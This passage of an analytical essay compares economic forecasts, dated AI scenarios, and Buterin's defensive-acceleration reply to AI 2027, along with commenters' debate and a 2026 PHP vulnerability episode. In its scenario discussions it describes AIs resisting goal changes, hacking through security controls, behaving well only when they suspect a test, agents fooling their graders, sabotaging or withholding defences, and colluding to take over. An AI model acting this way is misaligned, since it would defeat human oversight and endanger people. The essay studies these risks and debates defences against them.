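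The ranges around these medians are wide. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 percent, and the AI experts' was 2.3 to 9.3 percent. For participation, the economists' range was 45.5 to 61 percent. Combining all the economists' forecasts gives a 14 percent chance that participation would fall below 45 percent, a level with no modern precedent in the United States.

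The economists most often cited slow diffusion to explain why such capable AI would change growth so little, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Many therefore held a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Karger and colleagues concede that the historical figures shown in the survey may have biased the forecasts towards past trends.

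The researchers also measured where the economists disagreed. In their growth forecasts for 2030, differences over the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16 percent of the total variation, and differences over how fast AI would improve accounted for only 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. But the rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI capability, so someone who expects AI slightly better than people and someone who expects superintelligence would both choose it, and their different growth forecasts would look like a disagreement about economics. AI 2027 is at the far end of this category, so the survey provides little evidence of what economists would expect if its technical forecast came true.

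Opinions about AI progress may also have changed since the survey. In February 2026, another of the institute's panels considered the rapid scenario more likely, though its economic forecasts were similar.

### War, misaligned AI and political power

In all these scenarios, AI does what its owners want. Korinek and Suh's model has no armies, no elections and no AI with goals of its own. It also represents everyone as a single household that owns all the machines, so when wages collapse, the household lives off its capital. This makes the model easier to solve, but it leaves out who would own the machines and whether people without them would keep any influence. Korinek and Suh leave a fuller analysis of distribution, and the possibility of an intelligence explosion, for later work.

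When AI automates research in the economists' model, growth can accelerate without limit, and wages rise with it. In AI 2027, the same feedback leads to human extinction. The economists' model can't produce that outcome because its machines are only a means of production.

Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cited war, social collapse and existential risk from AI among their reasons for extreme outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. But for growth, the survey asked only for a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, so an economist who gave human extinction a 5 percent chance could submit the same three numbers as one who gave it none. The survey also covered six policies, from retraining to a "Manhattan Project" that would speed up AI. None was meant to keep AI under control, and respondents estimated the policies' effects only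 on growth and employment.

Jones studies existential risk separately from growth. His slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) list two papers on existential risk alongside his growth models, one of them about how much society should spend to reduce it. This separation lets him study growth without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is, but someone who reads only the growth forecasts could easily mistake them for forecasts of the future as a whole.

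He also argues that weak links could make AI more dangerous. A chain becomes much stronger only when nearly all its weak links are gone, but breaking one link ruins it. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory before the rest of the economy is automated. The dangers of AI could therefore arrive long before most of its economic benefits.

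## What happens year by year in the stories of gradual change?

Politics and war are harder to leave out of a year-by-year story than out of an economic analysis, because what happens each year depends on how people responded to the year before.

One of the most detailed stories of gradual change is *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, which the blogger L Rudolf L posted on February 17, 2025, about six weeks before AI 2027 came out. In this story, AI learns to do almost all office work, and by 2040 people have lost control of the world even though no AI ever seized power.

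### 2025 to 2027: software becomes cheap

In the first part of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, companies improve AI mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to favor whatever worked. The method suits programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. By 2026 the world produces more code in a week than it did in all of 2020, and by 2027 a simple app costs a few dollars to make. In late 2026 OpenAI releases a model called o6, which many people in Silicon Valley declare to be AGI. But it is unreliable and bad at long projects, and disappointment with it contributes to a fall in the stock market.

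Few people lose their jobs in these years. Large technology companies even take on more staff to manage their new products, although they almost stop hiring programmers. L Rudolf L gives several reasons why firms would stop hiring before they started firing. Non-technical managers are afraid of breaking systems they don't understand, and technical managers don't want their departments to shrink. Turning away an applicant is much easier than dismissing an employee. The people who can't find work are mostly young and seldom vote, so politicians have little reason to act.

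L Rudolf L argues for this step better than for any other in the story. It depends only on ordinary office behaviour, and it would still make sense if AI were somewhat better or worse than described. The same reasoning explains why many office workers in the early 2030s spend a few hours a day approving what AIs have done. Some firms that fire large numbers of people find out too late that one of them knew something essential. Firms replace foreign contractors sooner because doing so causes no trouble at home, so India and the Philippines lose their service exports while offices in rich countries are still full.

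### 2027 to 2030: AGI arrives and the world carries on

In 2027 Anthropic trains a model called Claude Epic, which it considers AGI. Its leaders explain this to President Trump and other officials, who can't see why this model matters more than earlier ones. By 2028 the company has AIs that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and much of AI research.

L Rudolf L gives two reasons why progress doesn't get faster and faster from this point, as it does from the corresponding point in AI 2027. The AIs doing the research need expensive experiments, the bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett describe, and they lack "research taste", the judgement to pick ideas worth pursuing.

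The second reason is closer to an assertion than an argument. In the story, people expect AIs to acquire taste through more training on long tasks, but around 2030 the models are still only about as good as people at long projects without a clear measure of success. Commenting on the story, Kokotajlo asked what human brains have that AI companies could neither copy nor work around by then. He accepted that experiments would slow the research, but he still calculated that superintelligence would be less than a year away.

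L Rudolf L replied that AI progress never slows down in the story. The models keep getting more intelligent, but a lack of intelligence holds up hardly anything, so people don't notice. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the important bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. The reply doesn't explain why the AIs' judgement on long projects takes so long to improve.

Earlier AI also limits what later AI can do. By 2027, simple programs that call a language model in a fixed sequence of steps handle most routine office work, which leaves less for the more independent agents that follow. A few AIs earn enough to pay for their own servers, but they struggle as people use AI to take their customers. L Rudolf L concludes that a single rogue AI would have a hard time defeating everyone else. Kokotajlo objected that a smarter system would still find many opportunities that existing ones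 had missed. L Rudolf L's argument works for AIs of similar ability, but it is much weaker for one that is far ahead.

Companies turn to robots because software no longer earns much. In 2029, OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots, each for about the price of a cheap car. Governments mostly try to preserve jobs. In 2028, the European Union requires human involvement in many company and government tasks. When American politicians debate a similar law, critics complain that people would only rubber-stamp the AIs' work and collect a salary. The law's smarter supporters agree, but see this as a way to give people an income without much disruption.

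### 2030 to 2040: robots multiply and people stop mattering

The American economy grows by only 5 percent a year in 2031 and 2032, when robots are still scarce. In 2033 manufacturers ship 40 million humanoid robots, which do the work of about 80 million people because they can work longer hours. Robot labour then equals that of roughly 1 billion people in 2035, 15 billion in 2037 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. These figures imply that it doubles about every five months from 2035 to 2040, which is not gradual. The factories in AI 2027 make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and L Rudolf L's factories reach that rate only three or four years later.

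In the story, AIs and robots do the work and could put down any revolt, so governments depend less on workers and have less to fear from them. L Rudolf L calls this the "intelligence curse". North Korea's government lets much of its population starve. The European Union pays its citizens through a patronage system too complicated for anyone to understand without AI. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks.

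L Rudolf L explains fairly carefully why rulers would be able to neglect people, but is less thorough about why the strongest rulers hold back. After the deaths in North Korea, the Chinese Communist Party commits to keeping at least a billion Han Chinese alive forever, at a standard of living of about $40,000 a year. In a reply to a reader, L Rudolf L said leaders' view of themselves would restrain them, and cited the historian Christopher Brown, who traced early British opposition to slavery more to Britons' pride in their own liberty than to concern for enslaved people. This is a single historical case, and in the story the American elite's sense of duty is already fading by the late 2030s.

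By 2040 the United States and China have divided up the solar system. Doctors can cure every disease, and most Americans are fairly well off, though billions of people elsewhere are still poor. Politicians and billionaires officially own or control the robots, but AIs make nearly all the decisions, and the owners no longer understand what is happening. They see their wealth rising and have no reason to intervene.

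### The assumption that alignment works

None of this could happen if the AIs turned against people first. Early evidence in the story is worrying because models resist attempts to change their goals. By 2027, however, researchers know how to make models corrigible, meaning they accept such changes. In one experiment, Anthropic takes a model so determined to write a sad novel that it hacks through security controls. Researchers then alter its internals to make it equally determined to write a happy one. The company runs Claude Epic under strict controls at first, then loosens them as evidence of safety accumulates and commercial pressure grows.

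L Rudolf L describes this success without giving much reason to expect it. One reader complained that the passage amounted to saying that someone had solved corrigibility. Kokotajlo agreed, asked for the reasoning, and worried that models would recognise the tests. A training method could then produce models that behave well whenever they suspect a test, which is weak evidence about what they would do with real power.

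Other details in the story make his worry more serious. By 2027 the models reason in a shorthand that people can only partly follow, and by 2034 the American military has millions of robot soldiers. If the tests had missed something, AI 2027's race ending could still happen a few years later. The slow pace gives researchers more time, but it adds little safety because L Rudolf L has them solve the problem before the slow part has really begun.

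The story also relies on luck. By 2030 anyone can obtain a model that will design unusually deadly viruses, and the world has no quick way to protect itself. L Rudolf L acknowledges that civilisation is taking a big risk and survives mainly because laboratory work is difficult, few people want to kill everyone, and AI surveillance is widespread. A reader who was studying the danger replied in March 2025 that models were already giving biologists detailed practical help in the laboratory, so the danger might arrive sooner than in the story.

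### Other stories with dates

Three days after AI 2027 came out, Yitz (2025) used it as the starting point for an alternative scenario in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*. In *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project welcomed the attempt as just what it had hoped for, and said the story is optimistic only for people who really don't want AGI soon.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG arranges them by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the best systems. In the slow one, "Plateau", developers run short of useful data by 2026, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. AI ends up useful but narrow. In L Rudolf L's story, reinforcement learning succeeds wherever a computer can check the answer, so the two stories differ on whether those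 checks can be trusted.

*Slopworld 2035*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a much darker ending without any superhuman AI. Hype, greed and overconfidence lead people to hand over power to AI that is dumber than they are. The story begins with a corporation buying a small architecture firm, which then declines, and ends in nuclear war. The author considers the story very unlikely, but thinks it is more plausible in some ways than the usual tales of doom. If even mediocre AI could do this much damage, a plateau in capabilities would not be enough to keep people safe.

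The number of leading developers also varies. AI 2027 has one American project in the lead. L Rudolf L's scenario has three strong American companies, and through 2027 open models are never more than a year behind them. In "Plateau", small, cheap models that run locally become the new frontier, so a lead in giant models matters less.

The stories differ just as much on work. In *A History of the Future*, AI can replace nearly everyone, but laws and habits keep many people in jobs with little to do. In *Slopworld 2035*, AI brings stagnation and inequality instead of abundance, so there is no great new wealth to support people who lose their jobs.

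How Europe fares depends heavily on the pace of change. In "Plateau", AI stalls, American investment dries up, and Europe gets its chance by building on open-source models. In L Rudolf L's scenario, the European Union adopts robots only a few years after the United States and China, but even this delay leaves it powerless. In *Europe 2031*, a scenario by a group of researchers, think-tank staff and investors, the continent also slides into irrelevance by default. The story starts with the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and splits in April 2027 into two branches, "The Drift" and "The Fight". Its writers want European leaders to change course, so they had reason to make the default path look bad.

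### What putting dates on events brings out

Unlike a general framework in which institutions slow AI down, a dated story has to put the changes in order, and the order can matter a great deal. In L Rudolf L's story, AI transforms office work several years before robots threaten manual jobs, so by then politicians already have practice dealing with job losses. If the robots had come first, the same governments might have responded quite differently.

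Stories can also show effects of a policy that someone who simply listed "regulation" as a brake on AI would probably miss. In L Rudolf L's story, the American government passes the PROSPER Act in 2033 to let ordinary people borrow money to buy robots and sell the robots' services locally. The robots are all much alike and open competition would drive profits to zero, so owners try to keep newcomers from getting licences. The families with the most money and connections often win. The law was meant to spread income, but it creates a small class of local owners.

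Numbers make it easier to find inconsistencies. Kokotajlo wondered why growth was only 5 percent in a world with such capable AI until he reached the passage about what the AIs still couldn't do. He also checked the claim that robot factories on Mars were on course to cover the planet by 2055. Starting from one square mile, they would need about 25 doublings, or a little more than one a year. But L Rudolf L's robots on Earth double every five months by then, and at that rate covering Mars would take a little over ten years. Building on Mars may well be slower, so the two rates don't contradict each other, but the author could explain the difference. For similar reasons, the Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* announced forecasting questions tied to milestones in its two stories, which run to 2035.

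In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said that by writing a story out, an author can realise that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or that the story has plot holes that can't be fixed. He also thinks people who argue about phrases such as "slow takeoff" could avoid some confusion if each of them pointed to a story.

A story can look gradual for years and still end in a fast takeover. *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, covers each year from 2022 to 2026. By the end, AI assistants are useful and popular but have not sped up economic growth. Many readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away found the story about right, but Kokotajlo later revealed that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He had stopped at 2026 because he found the takeover confusing to write about and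 wanted to publish the rest.

### Are social effects harder to foresee?

One objection to a story like L Rudolf L's is that nobody can foresee laws, cults and elections ten years ahead, even if the technology is somewhat predictable. Kokotajlo's 2021 story is a useful test of this objection because he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of that story's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share of fully right claims fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader, who spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, had the impression that technical claims were more accurate than claims about society.

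Kokotajlo foresaw that developers would move from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to agents working together. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be at each stage, and that he was somewhat lucky with the dates. He got some technical details wrong. For example, he expected AI agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

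Kokotajlo's worst miss was his prediction that AI propaganda would become so effective that by 2026 the internet would have split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. In the story, Mormons also build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and social network. Kokotajlo concedes that he basically got this wrong, though he is still very unsure how much hidden influence AI has had. He had assumed that technology companies would keep favouring the left in their moderation and that conservatives would leave for their own platforms. Instead, much of that moderation went out of fashion, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies moved towards Trump.

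He disputes that he exaggerated how fast AI would spread. His story had hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. The objection is therefore stronger for politics than for adoption, because people will often use a cheap, helpful product once it exists, while a political trend can reverse for reasons unrelated to AI.

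This record is a good reason to distrust the election results and the exact terms of the PROSPER Act in L Rudolf L's story. It matters less for the story's account of why managers avoid firing people, which doesn't depend on who is in power. AI 2027 is open to the same objection, since its two endings depend on a committee vote and on how far officials trust an AI's advice.

Kokotajlo's other important mistake was expecting new chip plants to ease the chip shortage in 2024. Most were late, and the shortage got worse. He agrees that he overestimated how quickly companies could build them, but disagrees that people who expect fast AI progress generally overestimate how fast things can be built. The robot factories in L Rudolf L's story would have to grow for years at a far faster rate than any chip industry has. Robots build the robots in the story, which would remove some of the usual delays,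 but the factories would still need land, energy and metal.

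## Could defensive technology keep pace with a hostile AI?

In L Rudolf L's story, by 2030 anyone can obtain a model that designs deadly viruses, and the world survives largely by luck. Vitalik Buterin wants people to build defences rather than rely on luck. He also thinks those defences would work better than AI 2027 depicts, because AI would make the defenders stronger too.

### Defensive acceleration

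Buterin described this approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in favour of faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that technology has improved life enormously and that delaying it does harm, but he didn't think the pursuit of profit would lead people to the right technologies. He proposed speeding up inventions that mainly help people protect themselves rather than attack each other. He called this d/acc, in contrast to e/acc ("effective accelerationism"), a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential.

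The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Buterin thinks it affects politics as well as safety. Switzerland's mountains, for instance, make it hard to invade, which has helped it survive while leaving much power to its cantons. Where attacking is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may never give up power.

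He sorts defences into four kinds. Resilient infrastructure lets people manage without long supply chains, biological defence protects them from disease, and cyber defence protects their computers. "Info defence" is for cases where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is, as with misinformation. One of his examples is Community Notes, a Twitter feature that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

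In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) likes Buterin's vision but finds important gaps in it. He points out that safety is a public good, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created, and Buterin doesn't explain how to make defence more profitable. Nielsen also worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be very easy to make if people knew how. If any exist, the only safe course may be to avoid discovering them.

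Buterin was more persuaded by the objection that good defences might take half a century to build, while AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In *d/acc* (2025), he therefore suggested ways to slow dangerous AI down. One is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, giving them a strong reason to secure it. If liability weren't enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week.

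### What if both sides have advanced AI?

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) he accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and disputes its ending. He reads the scenario as giving the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. Yet even in the scenario's race ending, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

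His argument is about deterrence, and he doesn't claim that people would win a war against such an AI. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. Deterring an attack requires much less of the defences than winning a war, but they would have to keep improving as fast as the AI does, or it could wait until they were too weak to deter it.

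Buterin's defences depend on three preconditions.

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the dominant AI doesn't control all of them.

2. The dominant AI can't hack every country's or city's defences at once.

3. It doesn't control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks governments might all depend on one large supplier, or might choose locally developed and open-source systems. He spends more time on hacking and persuasion because pessimists often assume that people have already lost in those areas.

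### Stopping an airborne disease

In the race ending, the AI uses biological weapons, so Buterin starts with disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air in buildings. Automatic tests could detect infections within hours, and other monitors could detect unknown viruses. Better vaccines and other treatments could strengthen the immune system. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, fast testing threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system 1.5-fold.

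If these effects are independent, together they cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). In a population without immunity, each case of measles infects 12 to 18 other people, and an 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.7 and 1. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined cut and says this would be enough to stop even measles, but a tenfold cut would leave 1.2 to 1.8 new infections per case, so the outbreak would still grow.

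The calculation also assumes that every measure reaches everyone. If a measure that cuts transmission k-fold reaches only a share c of contacts, average transmission falls to 1 − c + c/k of its old level. With half of all contacts covered, the three measures separately reduce transmission to 0.625, 0.667 and 0.833 of its old level. Together they reduce it to about 0.35, only a 2.9-fold cut.

| Contacts that the measures reach | Combined cut | New infections per measles case |
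|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 18 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Clean air everywhere, the other two for half | 7.2 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Half for each measure, independently | 2.9 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| The same half for all three | 1.9 | 6.3 to 9.5 |

Each measure would have to reach about 92 percent of contacts to stop even the least contagious version of measles. Most diseases spread much less easily, so partial coverage would prevent many epidemics. But the result depends more on how widely people install the equipment than on how well it works.

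Clean air is especially valuable because it protects even people who take no precautions. In a story in *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months, although only 60 percent of people follow the advice to wear masks and stay at home when infected. Widespread air filtering had already greatly reduced transmission. The world has 17 years to install the filters in his story, but five in the race ending of AI 2027.

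### Secure software and loyal advisers

Buterin expects defenders to win at computer security in the long run, though many security professionals think attackers will always find a way in. Attackers would find plenty of flaws if they alone had a superintelligent bug finder. But once everyone has one, developers can run it on their code before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find. Developers could also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property.

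In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin accepts that some bugs will remain, either because it is hard to specify what people want or because nobody bothers to secure unimportant programs. He thinks neither kind affects whether an attacker can take over the systems that keep people alive. His evidence from past bug rates is thin, since it comes from a chart based on a survey by an AI research tool. His better argument uses AI 2027's own premises. If 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 2,400 times human speed, can't write code without flaws that would allow such a takeover, superintelligence must be far weaker than AI 2027 describes.

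That is a good reason to think secure software is possible, but it doesn't show that the copies would write it for the people they intended to attack.

Buterin wants people to resist AI persuasion by getting their information from many sources and using AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. An early example of such an adviser is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. With a more advanced adviser, a person facing a superintelligent persuader would have help from an AI that was only slightly less intelligent. Researchers have since measured how persuasive AI is, but Buterin's proposal depends on how much a good adviser would reduce the effect.

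He admits that getting such advisers to everyone would be very difficult on AI 2027's schedule. He says that if a few decisions matter most, it might be enough to give good advisers to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make them. This would be much easier, but the dominant AI would have far fewer people to fool.

### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong and replied to it passage by passage. He objected that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the version of 2028 that he imagined but did not write, the leading companies buy their rivals, partner with them or drive them out of business. Nearly all new technology then comes from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, which are both misaligned. Abram Demski, another commenter, argued that Buterin's plan would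 therefore depend on these AIs. If some defence would stop the takeover, they could fail to invent it or could produce a poor version.

Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack and install the countermeasures quickly, but he didn't expect such an AI to exist. Even if some company built a trustworthy AI, he thought the extra work would put it more than three months behind, and that a six-month gap would probably be fatal. Followers are about three months behind today, but at OpenBrain's pace in the autumn of 2027, six months equals about 26 years of progress at the old speed.

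Tom Davidson, who has argued elsewhere that AI research could enter a runaway feedback loop, was more hopeful about the defenders. In the same thread, he replied that building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years, so a six-month lead might not matter much. On this view, even one laboratory solving alignment would help a great deal, and merging all the projects into one would be a mistake. Davidson's argument is stronger for filters and factories, which take time to build however clever the designer is, than for hacking and persuasion, where a large lead in intelligence could matter at once.

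Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. Davidson doubted that the company would make this much effort.

Kokotajlo compared the situation to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Experts could list reforms that would stop a company from gathering too much power, and OpenAI would not be carrying out most of them. Yet people don't conclude that the company is evil, because nobody agrees on what it should be doing. A misaligned AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenBrain's staff would have far more influence over their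 AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences, but in the scenario the company's leaders trust the AI.

Others in the LessWrong thread doubted that people would prepare in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. Another commenter, Viliam, guessed that fewer than 1 percent of people would have prepared for a biological attack. Buterin would answer that advanced AI makes installing defensive equipment much faster. But somebody still has to decide to install it before an attack that most people don't expect.

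Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the quick, clean attack at the end of AI 2027, which the team had kept simple partly to save words. But he said that surviving the first attack would not be enough. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still have to fight a huge army of robots from the American and Chinese economies.

### Could people make a deal with one of the AIs?

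Having several powerful AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will help people. Finnveden argued that if they were all misaligned, they might join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with people instead. An AI that changed sides could expose all the others, and people have laws and courts that make their promises more credible, whereas its partners in a takeover would already be lying to everyone else.

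Finnveden supported offering such deals but thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that people would offer enough, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson answered that an AI with modest wants might settle for a small share of future resources, and that a few people could make the offer. In the same thread, Thane Ruthenis thought no real deal was possible, because people could not check whether a superintelligence meant to keep its word, and any tool it gave them for checking could be part of the deception.

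In a passage of his 2023 essay that Nielsen quotes, Buterin worried that a balance between AIs would be "an inherently unstable equilibrium", because recursive self-improvement might let the strongest AI pull ahead very quickly. His reply to AI 2027 depends on the balance lasting at least until the defences are in place. If it does, and at least one strong AI is trustworthy, he has a good case that a sudden extermination is far from inevitable. AI 2027 assumes that neither condition holds, so his objection is more to the concentration of power in the scenario than to the extermination that follows.

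This may be why Buterin and Kokotajlo agree on so much policy. Both dislike trusting one dominant AI that its makers believe to be aligned, and both think that opposing open-source AI becomes riskier if nobody can be sure the leading AI is safe. But Kokotajlo disagreed with Buterin's preference for protecting people from attackers ("armor the sheep") over pursuing the attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). He pointed out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. He wants international regulation of AGI, which he thinks has a reasonable chance of working even if attackers usually have the advantage.

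### Shanzson's timeline

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write about five pages of his own scenario, running to about 2035. It would describe the early preparations, where events diverge from AI 2027, and how the misaligned AIs fail to take over. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would struggle to make the order of events work. For example, it might not be possible to build AI advisers good enough to resist a superintelligence until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI could already be undermining the people building them.

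A reader who posts as Shanzson took up the challenge with a timeline in which AI coding agents damage users' files in 2026 and open-source programmers build fairly effective protection. China spends heavily on making its AI easier to control, which slows its progress a little. In early 2028 a household robot kills its owner, and American military drones hit the wrong target. OpenBrain has to pause, and outside safety tests become compulsory.

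Later that year a struggling rival of OpenBrain releases a virus to hurt its competitors. A new American president seizes OpenBrain's models in 2029. China agrees to a pause in return for drugs and vaccines, and the world gains at least five years.

One commenter found the story somewhat plausible until early 2028, but objected that it then treated misaligned AI as cartoonishly evil. The commenter argued that Agent-4 would have every reason to make safe robots, because a murder would bring suspicion and new restrictions before it was ready to act. Shanzson replied that the accidents could come from more primitive models, hackers or someone retraining a robot on malicious material.

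Shanzson is right that accidents don't require a grand plan. But accidents wouldn't reveal careful, hidden misalignment like Agent-4's, and a government might respond to them by fixing the robots and keeping the AI. The timeline also makes little use of Buterin's defences. The virus spreads around the world, and the pause comes from public anger and a bargain over medicine. Warnings and regulation save the world in this timeline, which leaves Kokotajlo's question about how the defences get built in time unanswered.

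### Resilience or restricted access?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also want defences spread throughout society, but mainly against people misusing AI. In May 2026 they published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of jobs but not their optimism about safety. They explained that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can skip the reorganisation that delays AI's economic effects.

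Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, as they did in their original essay. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, the main techniques are well known, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities rare, governments would have to restrict open models and even paid access to strong closed ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect such controls to keep growing. If a cheaper training method then got around the controls, a society that had relied on them would have little else to protect it.

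Kapoor and Narayanan use software testing to show that people can adapt. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than unaided humans at finding certain flaws. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. They still struggled in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices could be at real risk again, and they want AI-assisted security testing for all of these. For biology, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

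If new technology spreads as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, defences probably will too. Hospitals and government offices are among the slowest adopters, and attackers wouldn't have to wait for them. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise part of this problem. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which they say the American government is bad at, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily.

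The two approaches can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders months to prepare, even if it can't keep a capability rare for long. They focus on how people use that time, and events in October 2026 provided an example.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. In 2024, security researchers found several bugs in it that nobody knew how to exploit, so its maintainers did not fix them. In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to develop a working attack. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about the problem for two years.

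Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that over the following months, the people involved quietly prepared fixes for the biggest web hosts. The public fix came out on October 21. They mostly kept the secret, and the mass hacking that many people expected did not come at first.

OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). But the defenders' lead was small. The first known attempts to use the flaws came on October 17, four days before the fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws on their own.

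The security company CrowdSec had a filter in place 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix, and 24 minutes later one of its customers' servers blocked an attempt. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses trying to exploit the flaws in the first five days. It found no mass exploitation, because no public method worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. The figures come from one company's customers, so they can't show what happened on unprotected servers.

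Reports still differ on how serious the episode was. In early November, the headline of Ferreira's article described a new version of the attack as ravaging servers. A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

This gives some support to Buterin's argument. AI helped defenders find a serious flaw in very widely used software, and they fixed the most important servers first. But they needed months of secrecy, so restricting access to knowledge was part of the defence. They were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers still run old versions of PHP, and Whittaker expects patching to go on for some time. The foundation is short of money, and bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. This is an example of Nielsen's public-goods problem, since AI has made flaws cheaper to find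 but this doesn't fund the work of fixing them.

Formal verification could remove some flaws before anyone exploits them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. Each proof covers only stated properties under stated conditions, so it doesn't make a whole system secure, but Buterin predicted this kind of progress.

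The proofs also suggest a partial answer to Kokotajlo's question about who would build the defences. People can use a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because a separate program checks it. Ruthenis had objected in the thread that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker, or prove something that people misunderstood. Keeping the checker small and testing it thoroughly reduces the first danger, but people would still have to understand what they had asked the AI to prove. Nobody has a comparable way to check a vaccine or a loyal adviser that an untrusted AI has designed.

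## Can a slow transition still leave people without power?

Air filters and secure software help against attacks, but people could also lose control of the world without any attack, through a long series of decisions that each seem sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published about two months before AI 2027, makes the best-known argument for this.

### Why institutions serve people

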